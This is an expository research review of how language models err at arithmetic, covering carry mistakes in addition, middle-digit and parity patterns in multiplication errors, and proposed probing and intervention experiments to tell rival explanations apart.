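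The researchers showed that the grouping of the digits, rather than the commas themselves, improved accuracy. Spaces, dots, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas if they grouped the digits from the right. Separators that grouped them from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, so the improvement did not come from having more tokens in which to compute. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when the researchers had it rewrite the problem with commas before answering, but using commas only in the answer helped much less.

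This effect and the period of three in GPT-5 have different causes. The errors Singh and Strouse found occur when the answer has one more digit than the inputs, which moves its groups out of line with theirs. In Bie and colleagues' test, that happens in about 60% of sums at every length, so it can't be why multiples of three are easier than other lengths. The difference can come from the incomplete group at the end of the inputs, which occurs only at the other lengths.

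GPT-3.5's other errors in Singh and Strouse's tests are more relevant to near misses. With the digits grouped from the right, the model got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of these, one digit was off by one, and it was always the last digit of a token. With the digits grouped from the left and no extra digit in the answer, 53 of 56 errors were off by one, and 51 of those were in the last digit of a token. A carry from one group of three to the next changes this digit. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have added reliably within groups and made nearly all its remaining mistakes in the carries between them.

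If Claude Opus 4.1 works the same way, its close carry errors should occur mainly in every third column. Bie and colleagues don't break the errors down by position within a token, and their test of independence would probably not reveal this pattern, because token boundaries are evenly spaced along the number.

Singh and Strouse also found that accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum required. This is expected if the errors come from close carries, because the total is 10 in 19% of columns that carry and 9 in 19% of columns that don't. A sum with many carries therefore has no more close carries, on average, than a sum with few.

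Grouping had a weaker effect on GPT-4, particularly the June 2023 version, but the effect was stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse presume that Turbo is a smaller model and suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward tokenization.

### Hidden reasoning and newer models

Before answering, many commercial models can write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. Bie and colleagues told the models to write only the answer, but don't report the reasoning settings. Raju and Netrapalli switched reasoning on for all their models. A comparison between models may therefore partly reflect whether each one wrote out steps before answering.

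This also limits what the errors reveal about internal mechanisms. The paths, circles and carry estimates found in smaller models explain how a network produces an answer, or its next digit, without written working. A model that writes the sum out from right to left doesn't need to estimate carries. The many close carry errors in Claude Opus 4.1 suggest, but don't prove, that it usually did not write sums out this way.

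Writing out the steps changes which sums a model finds hard, but doesn't make all of them easy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested addition with written steps at three stages of a model's later training. At every stage, the model was most accurate (96.8 to 100%) on sums where a carry passes through every digit, although smaller models that answer directly find long chains of carries especially hard. It was least accurate (65.6 to 73.8%) on sums whose digits suggest a carry but don't form a long chain. Errors near a carry boundary therefore call for caution, because they can also come from mistakes in the written steps.

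*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tests newer models on the tasks from *Number Cookbook*, which include arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between formats. Raising Gemini 3's thinking level from minimal to high increased its accuracy on unusually long inputs from 63.4% to 85.0%. It also increased the average number of tokens per request from 293 to 6,247. The same change lowered accuracy on shorter inputs from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra reasoning can introduce errors as well as remove them.

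On the long inputs, GPT-5.4 got 40.2% of answers right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 50.0%, although 65.2% of GPT-5.4's digits and 62.0% of Claude's were correct. These models are newer than the ones Bie and colleagues tested, but the scores combine many tasks, so they don't show whether long addition has improved or whether close carries still cause most of Claude's errors. No one seems to have published a repeat of Bie and colleagues' test on later models.

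## Multiplication errors

A model can go wrong in many more ways when it multiplies than when it adds. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the units column contains one digit product, 7 × 6 = 42, which gives a 2 and a carry of 4. The tens column contains two products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3, which total 49 with the carry. The hundreds column contains only 4 × 3, plus another carry of 4. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but the tens column of 99 × 99 totals 170, which gives a carry of 17.

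The middle columns collect the most digit products, while the outer digits of the answer depend on less. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured this with "relative information gain", the share of the uncertainty about an output digit that is removed by knowing certain input digits. For two three-digit numbers, knowing the last digits of the inputs removes 100% of the uncertainty about the product's last digit, but only 10% for the digit next to it. Knowing the first digits of the inputs removes 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit and 9% for its second. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn these simple relationships without doing the whole calculation, and GPT-4 did get the outer digits right much more often than the complete answer.

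### Is the last digit easy or hard?

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that older open models were good at the first digit but surprisingly bad at the last. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its confidence in the correct digit. These are the averages for ten products of two five-digit numbers:

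| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round the inputs. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, a model could calculate 600 × 400 = 240,000 and take the first digit, 2. This would be an approximate path for multiplication, but nobody looked for it inside the models.

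The low confidence in the last digit is weaker evidence against a last-digit path than it seems. For 592 × 392, both Llama models were most likely to end the number where the sixth digit should be, so their answers were often too short. Some of those answers may have ended in the correct last digit, but one or more places too early. Supplying the earlier digits removes much of this problem and raises confidence, but 0.43 is still low for a task no harder than multiplying two single digits.

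Deng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy exceeded 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle of the longer products, which is no better than guessing. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports this result alongside Gambardella and colleagues' finding that models do poorly on last digits. The two findings don't conflict, because Gambardella and colleagues tested models without extra training.

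### Why the middle digits stay wrong

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside small networks they had trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the units digit first, so they never had to predict a carry before reaching it. But a two-layer network trained on questions and answers got only about 1% of products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

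The two-layer network quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, then the hundreds digit, but it never mastered the other four. It got about 81% of digits right, which averages to about one and a half wrong digits per eight-digit answer. An answer can therefore be mostly right but still wrong because the network has not learned to calculate the middle digits.

Bai and colleagues then trained an identical network with the working written out, and gradually removed it. This network got every test product right. Its first layer combines pairs of input digits and stores the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieves those needed for each column. A probe could read the column total (here, the digit products plus the incoming carry) far more accurately from this network than from the failed one. When the researchers also trained a network to predict the column totals,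 it reached 99% accuracy without any written working.

One explanation is that ordinary training fails to teach transformers to connect distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out instead. If the digit products are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. In both explanations, the difficulty lies in gathering and adding the digit products, not in the multiplication table. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes the same weakness in a six-layer network, which wrote out the partial products correctly but failed when it had to add as many as nine of them in one step.

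Larger models also fail as products grow. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of input digits by the number that aren't zero, which gives 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50% at a score of about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to fail only at around 360, roughly two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. After training two Qwen models to follow particular methods, the researchers examined their mistakes and found 20 cases of an omitted partial product and no dropped carries.

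### The wrong answers of five small models

Bolton and colleagues provide the most detailed data on how wrong products differ from right ones. They asked five small models to answer 16,991 multiplication problems directly. The problems included every product of numbers with one or two digits and random samples of larger ones, up to three digits by four.

The researchers first tested the noisy quantization model of Wen and colleagues, in which errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best fit had an R² of −1.74, meaning its squared errors were 2.74 times those of a flat line at the average error rate. Products with carries were harder than products without them, but the carry potential's closeness to a whole number did not predict which products Qwen3.5-2B got wrong.

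Bolton and colleagues suggest that adding up partial products obscures the pattern. There is also a simpler reason to expect no pattern in the tens column, where the carry potential is the product of the two units digits divided by ten. It is 3.0 for 5 × 6 and 3.5 for 5 × 7, but a model that has memorised the multiplication table should be no more likely to get 30 wrong than 35. The formula also assumes the same noise for every carry, although carries vary much more in size in products than in sums.

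Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right digit. For 47 × 36, it would typically write an answer such as 1,672 or 1,652 instead of 1,692. A wrong digit chosen at random would have the right parity 44.4% of the time, and allowing for the model's preference for certain digits barely changes this figure.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
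|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The units digit is less informative. It had the right parity in 89.8% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors, but the chance level is 79.1% because three quarters of all products are even and the model favours even digits.

The pattern seems to occur in the middle digits of the answer, not specifically in the tens place. When the model multiplied numbers with at most two digits, it got about 3,000 answers wrong, and 2,920 of them had a wrong tens digit. When it multiplied two three-digit numbers, about three quarters of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, and 91% of those digits had the right parity.

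### Which mistakes keep the parity?

The shares in this table come from a separate calculation, which assumes that all input digits are equally likely.

| Mistake in 47 × 36 = 1,692 | Example | Relative difference | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the units too low by 1 | 1,682 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Whole carry from the units dropped | 1,652 | 2.4% | 45% |
| A digit product left out of the tens (here 4 × 6) | 1,452 | 14.2% | 66% |
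| Rough size wrong, last digit right | 1,682 | 0.6% | below 50% |

A carry that is wrong by 1 always changes the parity of the tens digit. Dropping the carry keeps the parity only if the carry was even, which is true for 26 of the 58 pairs of units digits that produce a carry.

A poor estimate of size does no better. If the last digit is right, the answer is off by a multiple of ten. Under the nearest-number rule, errors of 10 are more common than errors of 20, and errors of 30 are more common than errors of 40, so most wrong tens digits have the wrong parity. If the estimate is so poor that the tens digit is effectively random, the share of wrong tens digits with the right parity returns to about 44%.

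Leaving out a digit product keeps the answer's parity more often than chance because most products of two digits are even. Such omissions would preserve parity 66% of the time, which is close to the figures for Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so their weaker effect may not need a special code for parity. If omissions are the cause, though, these models' wrong answers to two-digit products should be off by about 10% on average. Omissions can't explain the 92.7% for Qwen3.5-2B.

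### A code that keeps parity and loses the digit

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more robustly than the exact digit. This fits a periodic code like the ones other researchers have found in GPT-J and Llama. If the circle of period 2, which separates odd from even, stays accurate while the circles of period 5 and 10 become noisy, the model will output a wrong digit with the right parity.

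For a model to get a digit's parity right but the digit wrong, the circle of 5 has to fail along with the circle of 10, because parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit. Suppose that candidate digits are scored on how well they match on each circle, and that the circles of 5 and 10 each count a tenth as much as the circle of 2. The right digit then scores 1.20, the other four digits of the same parity score 0.95, and the best digit of the opposite parity scores −0.89. A little noise will often lead the model to choose a wrong digit of the same parity, but rarely one of the opposite parity.

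Two studies of other models make such a code more plausible. In Bai and colleagues' successful network, the final states for the ten digits form a prism with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other, so parity is the largest difference between them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 300-million-parameter transformer's representations of the numbers 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. In larger models, both scores were nearly perfect. These numbers were already in the text, whereas Qwen has to compute the tens digit of a product.

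Fu and colleagues also show that a model's number representations can contain waves without forming a usable code. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, but probes could not read the last digit, or even the parity, better than chance. Finding periodic components in Qwen would therefore not be enough to confirm the explanation.

Keeping only the parity of the input digits would not be enough either. In 47 × 36, the parities of the four digits determine whether 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 is odd or even, but the tens digit also includes the carry of 4 from 7 × 6. The carry is odd for 32 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, and the parities of those digits don't determine which pairs. A model that gets the parity right in 92.7% of its errors must usually have taken the carry into account. This makes the result more surprising and harder to explain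 than if the model had only kept the parity of the inputs.

### Off by one in the highest columns

In columns further left, wrong digits usually differ in parity from the correct ones. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column 85% were, compared with about 20% for random wrong digits. These figures are based on less data because only the larger products have digits in these columns.

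Bolton and colleagues attribute these errors to carry noise built up from the columns to the right. A rough estimate of the product would cause them too, since an estimate that is slightly too high or low usually changes a leading digit by one. Rounding the inputs, as Gambardella and colleagues suggest models do, would produce the same pattern, so these errors don't favour either explanation.

### Does a 1.1% error mean that the model estimates?

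Bolton and colleagues link Qwen3.5-2B's mean relative error of 1.1% to a component that estimates the answer's approximate size, but random digit errors in long answers also give results close to the correct product. The positions of the errors further weaken the evidence. If the model replaced the tens digit of a product of two two-digit numbers with a random digit of the same parity, the average relative error would be about 2.7%. Doing the same to the hundreds digit of a product of two three-digit numbers would give about 0.3%. The measured 1.1% lies between these figures, so errors in a middle digit can explain it even if the model doesn't estimate the answer's size.

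The figure is evidence against a noisy exact algorithm that often leaves out whole digit products, because those mistakes would spread to the higher columns and make the average error much larger. Qwen3.5-2B could get the leading digits right by estimating the size of the product, or by adding the columns correctly and then writing a wrong middle digit. Even if it does estimate, the estimate can't explain why the parity of the tens digit is preserved.

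### How far the parity result extends

The strong effect appears in only one of the five models. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show it, since a model that mostly guesses would show no pattern in its errors. But low accuracy alone is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B still showed the effect on products of two three-digit numbers, where it was right only 26.5% of the time, while Gemma got 40% of the two-digit products right. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either, because Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, and putting spaces between Llama's digits did not produce the effect.

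Bolton and colleagues' significance tests treat every wrong digit as an independent trial, but each digit depends on the ones the model has already written. The test set also includes both 47 × 36 and 36 × 47, which the model may get wrong for the same reason. The gap between 92.7% and 44.4% is too large for this to matter much, but the exact p-values are unreliable.

The researchers measured the models' answers, not their internal states, so the periodic code is an inference from the errors. The parity pattern would look the same if Qwen3.5-2B encoded odd and even in some other way.

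## Tests that separate the accounts

The usual way to weigh two explanations against each other is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Here A and B are the explanations and E is the observation. If the ratio is near 1, E barely changes the odds between A and B, even if it is exactly what A predicts.

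### What one answer of 85 is worth

Suppose a model gets 36 + 59 wrong. The table shows how likely it is to answer 85 or 105 if all its errors have the same cause.

| Cause of the error | Chance of 85 | Chance of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry | 100% | 0% |
| Estimate from the tens digits alone | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise in the size estimate | 50% | 50% |
| Period-10 rival, with GPT-J's preference for smaller numbers | 62% | 38% |
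| Random wrong digit | 6% | 0% |

The figures for the period-10 rival come from GPT-J's own errors of ten, of which 62% were too low.

An answer of 85 favours a dropped carry over a noisy size estimate by a ratio of only 2, and over the period-10 account by 1.6. If the three causes were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 47% for the dropped carry, 29% for the period-10 account and 24% for the noisy estimate. The answer is much stronger evidence against random wrong digits, where the ratio is 18. An answer of 105 would rule out the dropped-carry account if it attributed every error to a dropped carry. In practice a few errors always have other causes, so ruling it out would take several such answers.

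Ratios from independent errors multiply, so ten errors of −10 and none of +10 would raise the odds of dropped carries over symmetrical noise about a thousandfold. If the model always fails on 36 + 59, though, asking it ten times provides only one piece of evidence. Even a thousand different errors would not separate two causes that give the same answer to every sum in the test, so the choice of sums matters more than how many there are.

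### Errors of ten in short sums

For two-digit sums, the sum of the two units digits is the most useful thing to record. The other columns in this table show further differences between the accounts.

| Cause of the error | Errors of −10 | Errors of +10 | With larger answers | Second choice for 42 + 34 = 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry | units sum of 10 or more | none | no change | no regular one |
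| Estimate from the tens digits alone | 15 or more, and some at 14 | 3 or less, and some at 4 | no change | 86 |
| Random noise in the size estimate | any; 45% at 10 or more | any; 45% at 10 or more | more errors if noise grows with size | 66 or 86 |
| Noise in reading out the answer | any; 45% at 10 or more | any; 45% at 10 or more | more errors only if the circles get less accurate | 66 |

Among random pairs, 45% of sums have a carry, so a −10 error is 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely to fall on such a sum if the cause is a dropped carry rather than readout noise. Six independent −10 errors, all on sums with a carry, would favour a dropped carry by a factor of about 120. A −10 error on 42 + 34 would be strong evidence for readout noise, because that sum has no carry to drop.

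Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between −10 errors and carries in GPT-J, but they compared only sums with a carry to sums without one. Sorting the errors by units sum, from 0 to 18, would test the tens-only estimate more sharply, because if the model used that estimate, all its −10 errors would come from the 15% of units-digit pairs with the largest sums.

The size of the answer might separate a noisy estimate from noise in the readout, and either of them from a mistake in adding the tens digits. The units digits cannot separate these accounts. If the estimate's error had a standard deviation of 2% of the answer, that standard deviation would be 1 for answers near 50, 2 near 100 and 4 near 200. Under the nearest-number rule, the failure rate would rise from almost zero to 1.2% and then 21%. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all make more errors with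 larger numbers, as this predicts. But GPT-J also seems to store three-digit numbers differently, which could cause the same trend. Comparing answers near 110 with answers near 190 would avoid that problem, since both have three digits.

The last column of the table uses the model's second choice, the number with the second-highest logit. Researchers can record it for every sum, including those the model gets right, so GPT-J would provide 10,000 observations instead of 1,950. For 42 + 34 = 76, the tens-only estimate is 79, which makes 86 the closest rival. Periodic logits with a downward slope favour 66. If dropped carries caused the errors, the number ten below the answer should be a strong rival only in sums with a carry, so 66 should not be one here.

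The model's second choice could also test the circles more directly. Two numbers 100 apart, such as 76 and 176, have the same position on all four of GPT-J's circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons that raise and lower logits with a period of 200, and suggest that these may separate answers below 100 from those above. If so, switching them off should bring the logit for 176 much closer to the logit for 76, while leaving those for 66 and 86 unchanged.

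### Carry errors in longer sums

When a model writes a long answer from left to right, researchers should record the raw column sum immediately to the right of the wrong digit. The next table shows where carry errors should fall when a model adds two long random numbers. The figures for a continuous estimate assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Raw column sum | Share of columns | Carry errors, one-column lookahead | Carry errors, continuous estimate | Carry errors, random slips |
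|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9% | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% | 71% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Any other | 72% | 0% | under 1% | 72% |

Unlike one-column lookahead, a continuous estimate also fails at 10 if the columns further right add very little, because the carry potential is then barely above 1. It fails equally often at 8, when those columns add almost enough for a carry. Random slips don't depend on the column at all. (If the model passes carries along from column to column, some random slips will first show up beside a 9, but there will be no excess at 8 or 10.)

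The close carry counts for commercial models can't settle this, because Bie and colleagues sorted the models' errors by column total, which includes any incoming carry, rather than by raw column sum.

A few chosen sums would be more efficient than random ones. All three sums below carry into the thousands, so the right answer starts with 4 and an answer that misses the carry starts with 3.

| Sum | Raw sum of the hundreds | Carry potential | One-column lookahead | Continuous estimate, noise of 0.05 |
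|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,495 + 2,595 | 9 | 1.09 | has to guess | 4% errors |
| 1,455 + 2,555 | 9 | 1.01 | has to guess | 42% errors |
| 1,512 + 2,503 | 10 | 1.015 | no errors | 38% errors |

A model with one-column lookahead should do equally well on sums like the first and the second, while a model with a continuous estimate should do far better on the first kind. The third kind separates the accounts best, because it looks easy and only the continuous-estimate account predicts errors on it. The real noise for such short numbers is probably below 0.05, which would lower all the error rates but keep their order.

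Some existing data bear on these predictions. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) counted the errors Gemma 2 2B made on 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers. The model, which writes one digit at a time, got 3,329 wrong. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these, the tens digit in 66% and the units digit in 16%.

If this model lost carries at random, it would often drop the one carried from the units and answer 351 instead of 361 for 236 + 125, with the hundreds digit still right. It made at most one error of that kind, which is strong evidence against random carry slips in this model.

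The counts are also hard to reconcile with the continuous estimate, at least in its simplest form. The potential for the tens digit depends only on the units, and it is exactly 1 when they add up to 10, as they do in about 9% of sums. Even tiny noise should push an estimate of exactly 1 below 1 half the time, so the model should have written a wrong tens digit in about 14,000 sums. A cutoff between 0.9 and 1 would avoid this, but only with very little noise. One-column lookahead doesn't have this problem, because the units column alone determines the carry into the tens. However, Wen and colleagues did not fit their formula to Gemma 2 2B, and a model could easily handle the last carry differently from other carries.

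### Damage that affects one ability and spares another

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to infer the parts of human calculation from the mistakes of people with brain damage. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient who accepted slightly wrong sums but rejected wildly wrong ones. He was unsure whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but was certain that 9 was too large. They inferred that people calculate with two systems, one exact and one approximate, and that the patient had lost the exact one.

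That is a single dissociation, in which damage destroys one ability and spares another. But the lost ability may simply need more precision than the spared one. Suppose people had only one system, which estimated sums, and the damage left its estimates with a standard deviation of 1.5. For 2 + 2, an answer of 5 would be less than one standard deviation from the true sum, and 9 would be more than three, so the patient would accept 5 and reject 9. According to Discover's *A Head for Numbers*, the patient's lesion was also so large that it revealed little about where the brain represents quantity, except that the right hemisphere probably does so as well as the left.

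A double dissociation is much stronger evidence. It requires a second patient with the opposite problem, who still knows that 2 + 2 is 4 but can no longer judge rough quantities. If both abilities depended on one system and exact sums were just harder, damage could not remove the easier ability and leave the harder one.

An error pattern resembles a single dissociation, because it shows the effect of one fault but not what a different fault would have left intact. In language models, researchers can cause different faults deliberately and compare the results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves in GPT-2-XL, its answers were off by multiples of ten. When they removed the short waves, its answers were off by less than 6. This is a double dissociation between an answer's size and its last digit.

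Even so, the two abilities may not rely on separate paths. If one set of neurons added whole numbers stored as a mixture of waves, removing the long or short waves from its output would produce the same two kinds of error. These errors also came from deliberate damage, so the intact model's errors may arise differently.

### Reading the right answer from a wrong run

A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal state while it makes a mistake. Sun and colleagues took 800 three-digit sums, half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong, and trained probes on its internal state just before it wrote the answer. One probe predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct one. In the last few layers, both were right more than 90% of the time.

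Half the answers were wrong, so a probe that merely copied the model's choice would find the correct digit half the time. To reach 90% overall, the second probe must have been right on at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

Sun and colleagues considered whether the probe might be doing the sum itself. The input digits were already readable at layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only much later. A probe that could add the inputs should have succeeded at layer 5, so the later layers must contribute something. They think it more likely that the probe refines partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully than that the model stores a clean copy of the correct answer.

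Because the sample is balanced, the probe might also correct errors without finding a separate record of the right answer in the model's state. The model normally gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, so in a sample with 50% errors, uncertain cases are far more likely to be wrong than usual. If 4 and 5 are nearly tied in the model's state, and the model usually errs by choosing 5, a probe can correct many errors by choosing 4 in close cases. Testing the same probe on close cases that the model got right would show how much of its success comes from this.

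The researchers also trained detectors to predict whether the model's hundreds digit would be right. Most were more than 90% accurate, and some were close to 95%. Like an error of ten, this result needs careful interpretation. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers is 19 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one. But if only 1% of answers are wrong, a warning raises the odds of an error from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 5, so about five warnings in six would be false alarms.

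The model's internal states for right and wrong answers may also differ by degree, with no sharp boundary between them. Wen and colleagues infer this from Qwen3-4B's final layer, where they could read the model's chosen digit 98.8% of the time and the correct digit 94.9% of the time, but a probe for whether the two matched was right only 82.4% of the time.

None of these probes shows which cause produced an error. A probe could decode the correct digit whether the error came from a dropped carry, a poor estimate or a faulty readout, as long as the model's internal state still contained enough of the calculation.

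### Why readable information may not be used

A probe can read information that the model's later layers don't use, because researchers train the probe's own weights on labelled examples. For example, a state might contain two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *y* records the right answer but the next layer multiplies *y* by zero. A probe could read the answer from *y* perfectly, yet changing *y* would have no effect on what the model writes.

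Attempts to use probes to correct models' errors have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues' detectors were still about 85% accurate, without further training, on word problems that involve only addition. When a detector flagged a step, the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. At best, this corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps (21 of 178). Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on single digits, and it corrected only 0.08% of the digits Qwen3-4B got wrong. They suggest that internal states stored from the first attempt still influenced the second.

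Adding the probe's own direction to Qwen3-4B's final state worked much better and corrected 31% of the wrong digits. But this pushes the model directly towards a particular digit just before it writes one, so it would help regardless of what caused the error. Naganna and colleagues' repairs of failed sums in Llama 3 8B have the same limitation, because they copied activity from runs where the model had found the right answer.

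### An intervention that would settle the cause

A decisive test would start with a natural error and repair one suspected part without supplying the answer. Suppose that a model answers 85 for 36 + 59. Researchers could copy a single component into this run from another sum that the model gets right:

| Component copied into the failed run | If the cause is a dropped carry | If the cause is a wrong size | If the cause is a faulty readout |
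|---|---|---|---|
| Carry signal from 17 + 28 = 45 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Size of the answer from 43 + 53 = 96 | 85 | 95 | 85 |

The sum 17 + 28 has a carry from the units, but its answer, 45, is far from 95. The sum 43 + 53 has no carry, and its answer, 96, is close to 95 but has a different last digit. Since neither sum equals 95, a copied part that corrected the error would have to do so through its normal function. If neither copy changed the answer, the fault would probably lie in the readout or in some part that the researchers hadn't considered.

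Two controls would make the result more convincing. The size 96 is slightly above the true sum, which could favor 95 over 85 if the two were nearly tied, even if the readout caused the error, so the researchers should also try 94, for example from 42 + 52. They should then copy the suspect part from the failed run into 37 + 58, which the model gets right. If that part caused the error, the answer should fall from 95 to 85.

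The difficult step is finding both parts in the same model. Feucht and colleagues located neurons that produce the circles for the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, and Baeumel and colleagues located neurons that pass on a carry in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-J would be a good model in which to look for both, because it made at least 445 errors of −10 on two-digit sums, enough to choose the components using half of the errors and test them on the other half.
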